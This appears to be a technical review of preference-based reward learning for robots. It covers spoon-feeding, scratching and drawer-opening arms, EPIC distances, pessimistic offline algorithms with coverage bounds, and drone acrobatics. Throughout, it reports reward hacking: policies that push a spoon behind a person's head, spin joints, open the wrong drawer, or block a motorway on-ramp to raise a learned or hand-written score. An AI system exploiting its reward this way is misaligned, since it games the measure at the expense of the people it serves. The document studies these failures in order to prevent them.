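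The real reward model had many inputs, but Tien and colleagues found this error by computing how its score changed with each one. A correct reward would rise as the spoon moved back towards the mouth and fall once the spoon had passed it. The learned reward kept rising, so the policy earned more by moving the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Most of the recorded runs approached from in front, and the held-out runs came from the same process, so they could hardly reveal the mistake. A pessimistic method would have given no credit for moving the spoon past the mouth, because a reward based on unsigned distance fits the frontal clips just as well and scores that motion lower.

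The reaching arm folded itself up and spun. In the held-out test, the reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but its training data had no fast spinning. In the recorded runs, joint speed was slightly higher at moments of high reward, and the model had given speed a small positive weight. A weight of 0.02, for example, adds only 0.1 points at a speed of 5, too little to change the result of many comparisons. At a speed of 100 it adds 2 points at every step, and the policy can reach that speed by spinning. The scratching arm similarly twirled its last section near the itch without scratching it.

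### Inputs, noise, network size and hidden causes

The true reward for reaching depends only on the gap between fingertip and target and on the torques at the joints. The reward model also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs, the policies improved drastically, although held-out accuracy rose only slightly. The more of these inputs they left in, the worse the policies did. Removing inputs did not help with feeding, because there the network misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is essential to the task.

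The team also tried imperfect simulated raters, adapted from those of Lee and colleagues. The reward models' accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse. One rater, which tended to err when two runs were close, mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Adding more of its comparisons seemed to make the policies worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed the same. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy fitted to fewer comparisons.

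A rater who skipped pairs in which both runs were poor also did harm here, although Lee and colleagues had found such a rater harmless. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during policy training. Tien and colleagues collected all of theirs beforehand, so later comparisons could not replace the information about bad behaviour lost with each skipped pair.

Larger networks improved performance steadily only on the feeding task, and only with the full set of comparisons. On the reaching task, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network.

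Performance changed most when the reward model lacked information that affects the true reward. With full inputs, the feeding policy in this test succeeded in 97.3% of runs. When the reward model had no information about the food, the resulting policy succeeded in only 4.0%, because the arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of runs, even though it also lacked information about the food. A controller may therefore need fewer sensors than the reward model used to train it, and a team that fits its reward model only to the robot's own sensor readings could overlook this difference.

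The 0.973 is well above the 0.603 in the main feeding test, and Tien and colleagues do not explain the gap. They may have used a larger network, which would fit their finding that results in that task improved with network size. In any case, how severe the failure is depends on details of the set-up that held-out accuracy hardly reflects.

The reward model failed on the scratching task even with perfect labels, complete information, no irrelevant inputs and a larger network. A proper scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, to have moved a minimum distance since the last contact, and to press no harder than a set limit. The network received all the measurements needed to detect this but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved drastically once the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. But someone has to define a scratch by hand to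 supply that input, which is part of the work that preference comparisons are supposed to avoid.

### A distance between reward functions

Since held-out accuracy is a weak test, researchers have looked for a direct way to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. This is difficult because different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does "shaping", which adds reward when the robot enters a promising situation and subtracts it when the robot leaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance that ignores such differences, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

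The calculation starts by removing any shaping. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The adjusted reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for situations and actions drawn at random, E is the average over those draws, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. A shaping payment changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so it cancels. The experimenter then chooses a collection of moments of behaviour, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over it. The distance is

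D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rise and fall together, about 0.707 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposite.

In the spoon example, the EPIC distance between the two rewards, minus distance and minus signed distance, is 0 over positions in front of the face, 1 over positions behind it, and 0.707 over positions spread evenly on both sides. Each value is correct only for the positions used to compute it.

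Tien and colleagues found the same dependence in their networks. They measured the distance from each learned reward to the true one, first on the runs used to fit it and then on the behaviour that arose during policy training:

| Reward network | On the fitting data | On behaviour during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (three layers of 256 units) | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller (layers of 128 and 64 units) | 0.233 | 0.598 |

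The larger network looks better than the smaller one on the fitting data but worse on the policy's behaviour. If we convert the distances back into correlations with the true reward, the larger network's correlation falls from about 0.91 on the fitting data to zero in the situations the policy visited, while the smaller network's falls from 0.89 to 0.28.

Label noise produced a similar reversal. On the fitting data, a reward model fitted to a noisy rater's answers had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one fitted to perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but on the policy's behaviour its distance was larger (0.164 against 0.130). EPIC did detect the problem with the reward model that lacked information about the food, which had a distance of 0.684 even on the fitting data.

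Gleave and colleagues reported that EPIC gives similar results across a range of coverage distributions. Their mathematical guarantee limits how much true reward a policy can lose by following the learned reward, but it requires the coverage distribution to include everything that the best policies for the true and learned rewards would do. A collection of frontal approaches does not meet that condition if the best policy for the learned reward goes behind the head. Gleave and colleagues advise measuring over a broad range of plausible behaviour, such as runs with random actions.

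Other researchers have found faults in the EPIC calculation itself. Its first step draws situations independently, so the network may have to score a spoon that is at the mouth one instant and on the floor the next. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate for moments so unlike the data it was fitted to. *STARC* (2023) proves that, for any distance of EPIC's type, a small value does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

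EPIC also needs the true reward to measure a learned reward's error, and a team with a real robot doesn't have it. The team can only use EPIC to compare learned rewards with each other, which misses any mistake they share. Disagreement within an ensemble has the same limitation.

### Wrong drawers on a physical arm

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed a related failure outside simulation. They trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of several, then ran them on a Franka arm, a research robot with seven joints. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Nobody had fitted Robometer to comparisons for this task, so the case is a looser parallel to the feeding arm.

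| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials. The two trained policies' rates of wrong-drawer failures differ by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The success rate improved, so an engineer who watched only that measure would have had no reason to stop.

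Robometer had also passed an accuracy check. Given a successful run and a failed run chosen at random, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. That fell to 54% when the robot had opened the wrong drawer in the failed run. The overall figure was still high because only about 17% of the failures in simulation were wrong-drawer runs. Robometer scored the other failures, mostly attempts that achieved little, below the successes about 91% of the time, which gives a weighted average of 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

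Policy training replaced the feeble attempts with behaviour that scored higher, and opening both drawers scored higher. Luo and colleagues derive a check from this that needs no policy training. They sort the starting policy's runs by outcome and see whether any kind of failure scores above the runs it could replace. If one does, they predict that training will make it more common. This prediction held in all nine of their studies. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, they correctly identified the only one in which training would make the robot stack the wrong block more often. The rate in that arrangement rose from 20% to 69%. The check still requires someone to think of the kind of failure beforehand and recognise it in the recordings.

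They also repaired this particular fault by rescoring each run on altered images that showed every object not named in the instruction back in its starting place, so that opening the wrong drawer earned nothing. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 18.3% of trials and failed by opening the wrong one in 10.8%.

### Two repairs that failed

The feeding arm failed under distribution shift, so Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the policy for straying from the fitting data. They trained a second network to distinguish that data from the policy's own behaviour, used it to estimate the distribution shift, and subtracted a multiple of the estimate from the reward. None of the multiples they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped, and the misidentification got worse. The second network stayed fixed during policy training, which gave the policy another learned score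 with errors to exploit.

They also tried online comparisons, starting from a reward model and policy trained offline. In each round, they took ten runs from the latest policy, added synthetic labels comparing these with one another and with earlier runs, and trained the reward model and policy further. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was still very low and the policy still performed poorly.

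This is compatible with the finding of Christiano and colleagues in 2017 that policies do badly when all the comparisons come early. That experiment showed only that early comparisons were not enough for its tasks, and the later experiment suggests that continuing comparisons may not be enough either. Several of the 2017 tasks mainly reward forward speed, much like the half-cheetah task in which Tien and colleagues found little wrong with the reward model, whereas feeding and scratching depend on several conditions at once.

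Online comparisons should at least correct the error in the spoon example, since one comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head distinguishes the two candidate rewards. The policy may then shift to another error. Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary, and it does not show whether the original errors persisted through all 50 rounds or new ones kept replacing them.

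### Asking raters for reasons

When a rater chooses between two clips without giving a reason, the choice does not show which difference mattered to them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who wants a box big enough for toys and always sees a large red box beside a small blue one. Size and colour explain the rater's choices equally well. If the colours are swapped, a reward model that relies on colour will favour the small box.

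Their remedy is to collect a short reason with the choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, ψ, and the reward model represents each clip as a list of the same length, φ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder:

part along the reason = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, remainder = φ − part along the reason

The fitting procedure makes the first part account for the rater's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainders to contribute equally to both clips' scores, so colour can have little effect on the result.

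Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which the larger cube was always one colour during fitting and the other colour in the test. For picking up the larger cube, an ordinary reward model scored 0.540 after the swap, barely better than guessing, while the version with reasons scored 0.820. Part of that gain came from also fitting the model to a second task in which the larger cube was blue instead of red, which raised accuracy to 0.600 without any reasons. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy was still 0.783. In a test with four tasks, reasons raised accuracy on picking from 0.707 to 0.773 but lowered it on pulling from 0.907 to 0.860.

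A program wrote all the labels and reasons, and in this test the reason was always the same true statement about size. The reward model therefore received exactly the information it lacked. Real raters may give vague or incomplete reasons, or fail to notice what swayed them.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used 350 comparisons by real people in a simulated off-road navigation task. Raters also ticked reasons such as safe clearance, smoothness or a shorter path. The researchers added the learned reward, at a low weight, to an ordinary task reward. Using the reasons may have helped, but a simpler technique did at least as well. Success rose from 66.7% to 73.3% when the reward model also had to predict the ticked reasons, and to 75.0% when the researchers instead penalized large or rapidly changing rewards.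 At a higher weight, the penalty alone gave 81.7% and the reasons alone gave 68.3%.

### Asking better questions

Another approach is to choose comparisons that can separate a real cause from a coincidence. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds to test this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In several of them, a character carries a glass of water that ripples when the character moves. In a good run, the character walks straight to the goal and stops, so still water coincides with success, and a reward model can learn to reward the character for standing still anywhere.

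The new method selects the runs whose ranking should reveal most about the reward and adds each to a complete ranking from best to worst, which yields many comparisons from a few questions. In a world with lava to avoid, the average true score was 17.65, compared with 8.70 under the ordinary method, and the standard deviation across five random seeds was 1.97 instead of 12.83. With the ordinary method, some seeds had learned the right goal and others a coincidental pattern, so one good training run is weak evidence that the next will be good. The evidence for the new method is also weak, since it comes from five seeds in toy worlds with simulated raters that made few mistakes.

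In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) model the reward as a weighted sum of named features, such as a coffee cup's tilt and its distance from a laptop. People who demonstrate a task tend to attend to some features and neglect others. The robot estimates which features they neglected, discards what it had inferred about those features, and chooses pairs of motions that differ in them for the person to compare. It can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

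In simulation, this raised the normalised true reward by 13.0% over standard active questioning after five questions, averaged over 20 set-ups, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with twelve people, each of whom answered ten questions per task, the choice of questions and the explanations each improved the result significantly. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. In some simulations, though, where people had neglected only one feature, explanations that directed attention to it helped at first and then made the reward worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

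Merker and colleagues then had a Franka arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the earlier demonstrations had neglected the cat, the paths produced by standard questioning brought the knife substantially closer to it than those produced by targeted questioning. The arm executed only the top-ranked paths from simulation, so the trial provides sensible examples but no failure rate.

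The method also depends on someone listing the right features. If the only feature listed for a feeding robot were the signed distance to the mouth, no weight on that feature could express that the spoon should stop at the mouth.

All the questions in the study used simulated motions because letting a real arm carry out arbitrary ones is unsafe. Merker and colleagues note that a safety filter, which overrides dangerous commands, would not solve this problem. With a filter, raters would see only acceptable behaviour, and reward models fitted to such data score unacceptable behaviour too highly.

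### Correcting a reward written by hand

An engineer who knows that the spoon belongs at the mouth can write that part of the reward directly and leave the rest to comparisons. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, define the reward as a sum:

reward = prior reward + learned correction

The prior can be a rough formula or a reward learned earlier from demonstrations. It stays fixed while the correction is trained on the comparisons. In a simulated button-pressing task, refitting a demonstration-based reward to comparisons left success stuck at 20%, while adding a correction to the same reward raised it to 100%. A program provided most of the labels in these experiments. The researchers also transferred policies to a physical Franka arm, where their method reached high success rates with less training than the method it builds on.

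A formula that produces thoroughly bad behaviour is a harder case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block a motorway's on-ramp, because merging vehicles would slow everyone down. The proposed method compares runs of the current policy with runs of a safe but mediocre reference policy, here one that imitates human driving, which sets the exploit against an acceptable alternative.

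The method restricts the correction in two further ways. It keeps the correction close to zero for pairs that the formula already ranks correctly. When the formula ranks a pair wrongly, the method keeps the correction close to zero on the better run, so the correction has to fix the ranking mainly by lowering the worse run's score. This suits hand-written rewards, which usually go wrong by scoring something undesirable too highly. The method relaxes both restrictions over time, in case the formula has other faults.

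Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a small grid world, using synthetic labels and three seeds. It matched or beat every alternative in all four, including Cao and colleagues' correction method and learning a reward from scratch. Some alternatives eventually did as well, but their performance swung up and down as comparisons accumulated, so a team without the true reward would not know when to stop.

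Training policies for longer on the repaired rewards gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, training beyond the length used during the repair eventually lowered the policy's true reward, and the learned score alone would not have revealed the decline.

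## What proofs say about coverage

None of these repairs comes with a guarantee. Theorists have asked which comparisons, and how many, would guarantee a policy close to a target policy, such as the best one possible. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) answered this for offline comparisons in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier proof applied only to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, but theirs allows much more general families, including neural networks.

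The method is pessimistic, meaning it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the comparisons. In this setting, raters compare whole runs of H steps instead of short clips, and the true reward may depend on the run as a whole.

### Planning against the least favourable reward

The algorithm is called FREEHAND. It starts with a fixed set of comparisons and a family of candidate rewards, such as every function that a given network can represent. It then takes three steps:

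1. Find the reward in the family that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is the usual fit with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Keep every other reward in the family that explains the choices nearly as well, meaning that its log-likelihood is within a set amount ζ of the best.
3. For each policy, find the kept reward under which it gains least over a reference behaviour. Choose the policy whose smallest gain is largest.

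Write J(π, r) for the average total that policy π earns under reward r. The last step is then

chosen policy = argmax over π of { min over kept r of [J(π, r) − J(reference, r)] }

The slack ζ determines how cautious the algorithm is. When ζ is 3, a reward stays in the set if it makes the recorded choices at least a twentieth as probable as the best-fitting reward does. Raising ζ makes the set less likely to exclude the true reward, but raising it too far keeps implausible rewards that make the policy overly cautious.

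The reference is needed because comparisons determine only differences between totals. If one candidate scored every run 100 points lower than the others did, it would give every policy its lowest value, and the other candidates would have no influence on the choice. Subtracting the reference's score cancels such offsets. Zhan and colleagues recommend using recorded behaviour from the comparisons as the reference.

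FREEHAND keeps every reward in the family that fits the data well. An ensemble of three reward models only roughly approximates this kept set, because three networks fitted to the same frontal approaches may all reward moving the spoon behind the head. FREEHAND also finds the least favourable reward separately for each policy, whereas Tien and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on the feeding arm.

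### The rule applied to the spoon

In the feeding example, x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres. Frontal clips cannot distinguish the rewards −|x| and −x, so both stay in the set. For simplicity, we score only the spoon's final position and assume the reference stops at x = 10, where both rewards are −10.

| Final position | Gain under minus distance | Gain under minus signed distance | Smaller gain |
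|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm in front of the mouth | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| At the mouth | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 cm behind it | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind it | −10 | 30 | −10 |

The pessimistic rule stops the spoon at the mouth, where it gains 10 under either reward. An ordinary algorithm maximises only the fitted reward. If that reward is −x, the algorithm moves the spoon behind the head to gain 20, and would move it further if it could.

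A single comparison from behind the head can remove −x from the set. Suppose a rater sees one spoon stop at the mouth and another stop 10 cm behind it, and prefers the first. Under −x, the Bradley–Terry probability of this preference is about 0.00005, which lowers the log-likelihood of −x by 10. With a slack of 3, the algorithm discards −x.

A cautious rule can miss reward when the data don't cover the good behaviour. If the tool were a hairbrush and the person wanted it drawn backwards, the true reward could be −x. The rule would still stop at x = 0 and miss the 10 extra points available at x = −10.

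### The bound and its terms

Zhan and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target) − J(chosen) ≤ √( c × C² × κ² × log(𝒩/δ) / N )

Both values on the left use the true reward. The proof first shows that the true reward is probably in the kept set. If it is, the chosen policy's true gain over the reference is at least its worst-case gain, which is its gain under the least favourable reward in the set. The algorithm picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain is at least the target's. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of the target by at most the difference between the target's true gain and its worst-case gain.

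C is the coverage coefficient, which researchers also call the concentrability coefficient. It compares a candidate reward's error on the target with its error on the compared runs. Let r* be the true reward and r a candidate. For any two runs a and b, the candidate's error is

e(a, b) = [r*(a) − r*(b)] − [r(a) − r(b)]

C is then the largest value, over all rewards in the family, of

average of e(target run, reference run) / √( average of e(first compared run, second compared run)² )

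or zero if that value is negative. A large C means that some candidate can look accurate on the compared pairs while badly undervaluing the target. In the hairbrush case, the candidate −|x| has no error on frontal pairs but undervalues the target at x = −10 by 20 points. C is therefore infinite, and the theorem promises nothing about reaching that target.

N is the number of comparisons. Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as many comparisons, and a dataset with ten times the coverage coefficient needs a hundred times as many for the same guarantee. The constant c is the same for all problems, but the proof does not give its value.

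𝒩 measures the size of the reward family. It is roughly the number of distinct patterns of choice probabilities that the family can produce, where patterns that differ by less than about 1/N count as the same. For a weighted sum of d features, log 𝒩 grows roughly in proportion to d, so a reward with 40 adjustable weights needs about ten times as many comparisons as one with four. It therefore helps to leave out irrelevant inputs, as long as the family still contains the true reward.

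κ is the penalty for near-certain choices. It is one divided by the slope of the choice curve at its flattest point. For the Bradley–Terry model it equals 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R), where R is the largest possible difference between two totals. If R is 2, κ is about 9.5; if R is 5, it is about 150, and the required number of comparisons is about 250 times as large. A rater picks the better run 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6. Distinguishing those gaps takes many answers, but the algorithm needs their sizes to weigh one part of a task against another.

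When the target is the reference itself, C is zero, and the theorem guarantees with the same probability that the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference. A team with a safe but clumsy controller may find this more useful than a guarantee of approaching an unknown best policy. If the algorithm has to estimate the reference's average score from recordings, the estimate adds a small error that shrinks with more recordings.

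### What has to be true

The main assumption is that the true reward belongs to the family. Pessimism does not protect against a fault that all the candidates share. If every candidate in the spoon example were a positive multiple of −x, even the least favourable one would favour moving backwards. The feeding arm whose reward model received no information about the food had this problem, because no function of the model's inputs could distinguish a full spoon from an empty one.

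The theorem also assumes that raters choose according to a known curve applied to the difference in true reward. The curve need not be logistic, but people who judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues suggest, violate this assumption if the algorithm sums rewards, and so do people misled by a camera angle. More data can then make matters worse. If a wrong reward explains the answers better than the true one, its lead in log-likelihood grows with every batch of comparisons, while the slack hardly grows. Eventually the true reward drops out of the set, and the guarantee no longer holds.

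Pairs of runs must be independent draws from fixed sources. The feeding arm's comparisons don't meet this condition because they reused the same few hundred runs. Every run's total must also lie within a known range.

Theorem 1 assumes that the algorithm knows exactly how the robot and its surroundings respond to each command. In a second version of FREEHAND, Zhan and colleagues also estimate these responses from the recordings, keep every plausible model of motion, and plan for the worst combination of motion and reward. The bound for this version has an extra term that grows with the length of the run and depends on how well the data cover the target's movements. The bound does not allow for a simulator with the wrong friction or a motor that weakens after the recordings end.

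### Covering moments without covering runs

The per-step ratio measures how well the recordings cover the situations and commands that the target policy will use at each step. For each pair of situation and command, it divides how often the target policy produces the pair at that step by how often the recordings contain it there. The ratio is the largest result across all pairs and steps. The per-run ratio is calculated the same way for entire runs.

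The per-step and per-run ratios can be very different. Suppose the target always gives the intended command, while the recorded policy gives it with probability 10/11 at each step, independently of the other steps. The per-step ratio is only 1.1. But a 50-step recorded run matches the target throughout with probability (10/11)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 117. The per-run ratio is therefore 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a thousand recordings would contain eight or nine runs that match throughout, on average. For a controller that issues 50 commands a second, those 50 steps take one second. Over ten seconds, the per-run ratio is about 5 × 10²⁰.

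Zhan and colleagues state that the per-run ratio can be C to the power H when the per-step ratio is C. In their proof's example, the per-run ratio is infinite because the target's run never appears in the data.

When the reference is the second source of compared runs, the coverage coefficient is at most the square root of the per-run ratio. The required number of comparisons depends on the square of the coefficient, so in the 50-step example poor coverage multiplies that number by at most 117. The coefficient can be far smaller when the rewards come from a restricted family. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, for example, the compared runs need to vary in the features that separate the target from the reference, but no recording has to match the target from start to finish.

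### Two limits on every algorithm

Zhan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, succeed with per-step coverage alone, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. Their counterexample can be illustrated with a robot for which only the last two commands matter, and each can be gentle or firm. Either gentle commands earn a point each and firm ones earn nothing, or the reverse.

| Last two commands | Total if gentle is right | Total if firm is right |
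|---|---|---|
| Gentle, then firm | 1 | 1 |
| Firm, then gentle | 1 | 1 |
| Gentle, then gentle | 2 | 0 |
| Firm, then firm | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the recordings contain only the first two sequences, in equal numbers. Both commands appear half the time at both steps, so the per-step ratio is only 2. But every recorded run totals 1 whichever reward is true, so every comparison is a tie, raters answer at random, and collecting more comparisons would not help. Any policy's totals under the two rewards add up to 2, so under at least one of them it falls at least one point short of the best policy. In general, when the per-step ratio is at most C, the expected loss on some problem is at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and 1, regardless of N.

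The other limit applies when the recordings do cover whole runs. If the per-run ratio is at most C, some problems still force every algorithm to lose at least a constant times

min{ C − 1, √((C − 1)/N) }

In the hard case, one run is worth slightly more or less than all the others, and only one in every C recordings shows that run. Only comparisons that include such a recording provide information about its value. For large N, the resulting lower bound nearly matches the bound for FREEHAND in its dependence on C and N, so a better algorithm could not eliminate the effect of poor per-run coverage in the general problem.

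### When moments are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, found conditions under which per-step coverage is enough. The reward must be a sum over steps, and all the recordings must come from one memoryless policy, meaning one whose choice depends only on the current situation. They prove that, under these conditions, moving from the recorded policy to another multiplies the average squared error in a run's total reward by at most about H³ times the per-step ratio, where H is the number of steps in a run. The risk is that errors could cancel within each recorded run and then add up under the new policy. But when a memoryless policy visits a situation often, its runs combine many different beginnings with many different endings, so large errors in either would show up in the recorded totals.

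The gentle-and-firm example breaks this condition. A memoryless policy that chose each command by coin toss would produce all four sequences, and comparing "gentle, gentle" with "firm, firm" would reveal the right reward. The two recorded sequences could easily come from pooling the recordings of two human operators with different habits. Even if each operator were perfectly consistent, the pooled data would be useless for this question. Counting the previous command as part of the situation would expose the gap, because the recordings never show one gentle command following another.

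The improvement matters mainly for long runs. At 50 steps and a per-step ratio of 1.1, H³ times the ratio is 137,500, much worse than the per-run ratio of 117. Ignoring constants, the newer bound becomes better at about 160 steps. At 500 steps it gives about 10⁸ instead of 5 × 10²⁰, but 10⁸ is still far too large to serve as a labelling budget.

Jia and colleagues also give a bound for an algorithm without pessimism, which fits one reward to the comparisons and maximises it. This bound depends on how well the data cover both the best policy and the policy that training produces. In the spoon example, the trained policy goes behind the head, where there are no recordings, so the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Coverage of a good target policy alone is therefore not enough for a guarantee with this algorithm, but it is with a pessimistic one, which needs no coverage of the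 bad policies it rejects.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) combines the two ideas in a pessimistic algorithm that learns from comparisons and needs only per-step coverage of the best policy. The algorithm adjusts the reward, the estimates of future reward and the policy together instead of searching over every policy, but it needs further assumptions about the functions that estimate future reward.

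They also work out how many more runs are needed when each run is judged only as a whole. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 and the goal is a total within ε of the best. An algorithm that receives one noisy total per run needs a number of runs proportional to H⁴/ε², even when movement is perfectly predictable and coverage is good. The corresponding lower bound for an algorithm that sees every step's reward is H³/ε², which is 50 times smaller in a 50-step task (H = 50). With comparisons, the number of runs has the same leading dependence on H, but it is also multiplied by constants that depend on the rater's choice curve. Those constants can be large. Jia and colleagues consider their exponential growth with the range of totals fundamental to the Bradley–Terry model.

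Learning is also harder when a run's outcome is not a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, with recordings that show only whether each run succeeded. Some of these tasks, with H steps, need more than 2^(H−2) recordings before the expected loss falls below one eighth. For 20 steps that is 262,144, even though the per-step ratio is at most 2. Nearly every recorded run fails, and the recordings don't show which step went wrong. Comparing two failed runs would not help, because they tie. The itch-scratching arm had a milder version of this problem, since a scratch counted only if several conditions held at once.

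### Optimism during online learning

Collecting comparisons during training removes the dependence on a fixed dataset, but the algorithm must then treat uncertainty as a reason to try a behaviour rather than avoid it. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that favours behaviour that might be very good under some plausible reward, tries it, and learns from the result. The number of runs it needs depends on coverability, a property of the task, not of a dataset. Coverability is the per-step ratio that the best possible collection of recordings would achieve against every policy under consideration. The analysis extends to comparisons.

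Chen and colleagues warn against fitting a reward first and then exploring as though it were correct. A wrong reward can keep the robot in places where it gathers no information about the error, and in the worst case no number of runs is enough to correct it. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and the estimates of future reward together. The feeding arm that still failed after 50 rounds of online comparisons had also fitted its reward first, though nobody has shown that poor exploration caused the failure.

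In the spoon example, an optimistic algorithm would try x = −10, because one of the two rewards gives it a gain of 20. A rater would reject the result, and the algorithm would discard the reward −x. This is an efficient way to learn in a simulator or with a dummy head, but it should not be used with a real person.

### Using the results on a real robot

An engineer cannot use these bounds to work out how many comparisons to buy, because the coverage coefficient depends on the true reward and usually on an unknown best policy, and the constants are unspecified. A team can name a concrete target, such as a skilled operator's way of doing the task, and estimate how well the recordings cover it. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field in general, Steier (2025) recommends estimating proxies for coverage before trying to improve a policy, and holding back deployment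 when those proxies are poor. But a per-step estimate would rate the pooled recordings in the gentle-and-firm example as adequate unless the team had included the previous command.

FREEHAND's planning step is also computationally hard in general, because it must search every policy and, for each one, every reward that fits the comparisons. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical substitute that alternates between two networks. It adjusts the policy network to increase the policy's gain over the reference, then adjusts the reward network to reduce that gain, with a penalty for explaining the comparisons badly. They cite encouraging results for a similar technique in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the rewards are known. With neural networks, though, neither search is certain to find its optimum. If the reward search misses the least favourable reward, the guarantee no longer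 applies.

The κ term suggests that comparisons between short clips should be more efficient, since the clips' total rewards cannot differ by much. Zhan and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which raters compare two single actions in the same situation. This can avoid a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the run. But raters then have to judge each action by how well things would go if the robot acted perfectly afterwards, and few people can do that for a robot's joint movements.

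Even a small bound would leave room for accidents. The probability 1 − δ concerns the random collection of data, so a 95% guarantee means that the bound holds for at least 95% of the datasets that might have been collected, not that 95% of the robot's runs go well. The loss is also an average over runs, so a policy can come close to the best average while occasionally hitting somebody. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, prove a guarantee that also covers separate limits on quantities such as risk or resource use, and their method avoids the intractable search. It assumes that the recordings include measurements of those quantities and that the reward is known. The resulting policy may still slightly exceed the limits, which apply to averages.

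## Acrobatic drones trained in simulation and flown for real

In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) at the University of Zurich used online comparisons to teach a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to fly powerloops. In a powerloop, the drone flies round a vertical circle and is upside down at the top. The team gave the drone extra reward for behaviour that the comparisons left uncertain, whereas pessimistic algorithms such as FREEHAND avoid such behaviour. The policies learned entirely in a simulator and then flew a real drone without further training.

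### One annotator and 1,000 pairs

The simulated drones flew 30 million steps. At 50 commands a second, the rate the real drone uses, that is about 167 hours of flight. One person viewed 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips from these flights and rejected 64 pairs as impossible to judge. The other 1,000 pairs, including 76 ties, show about 42 minutes of flying, or 0.4% of the total. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

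For comparison, the team wrote a reward formula that adds points for speed around a circle and deducts them for jerky commands and for drifting out of the loop's vertical plane. They trained one set of policies directly on the formula. They also used it to produce synthetic labels for both the new method and an earlier one, Preference PPO, which does not account for uncertainty in the reward.

### A mean and a spread for each moment

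Five reward networks score every moment of flight. Their average serves as that moment's reward, and their standard deviation, or spread, as its uncertainty. For a whole clip, the method adds up the averages to get M. It adds up the squared spreads and takes the square root to get S. The predicted chance that the annotator prefers clip A is

P(A over B) = Φ( [M(A) − M(B)] / √(S(A)² + S(B)²) )

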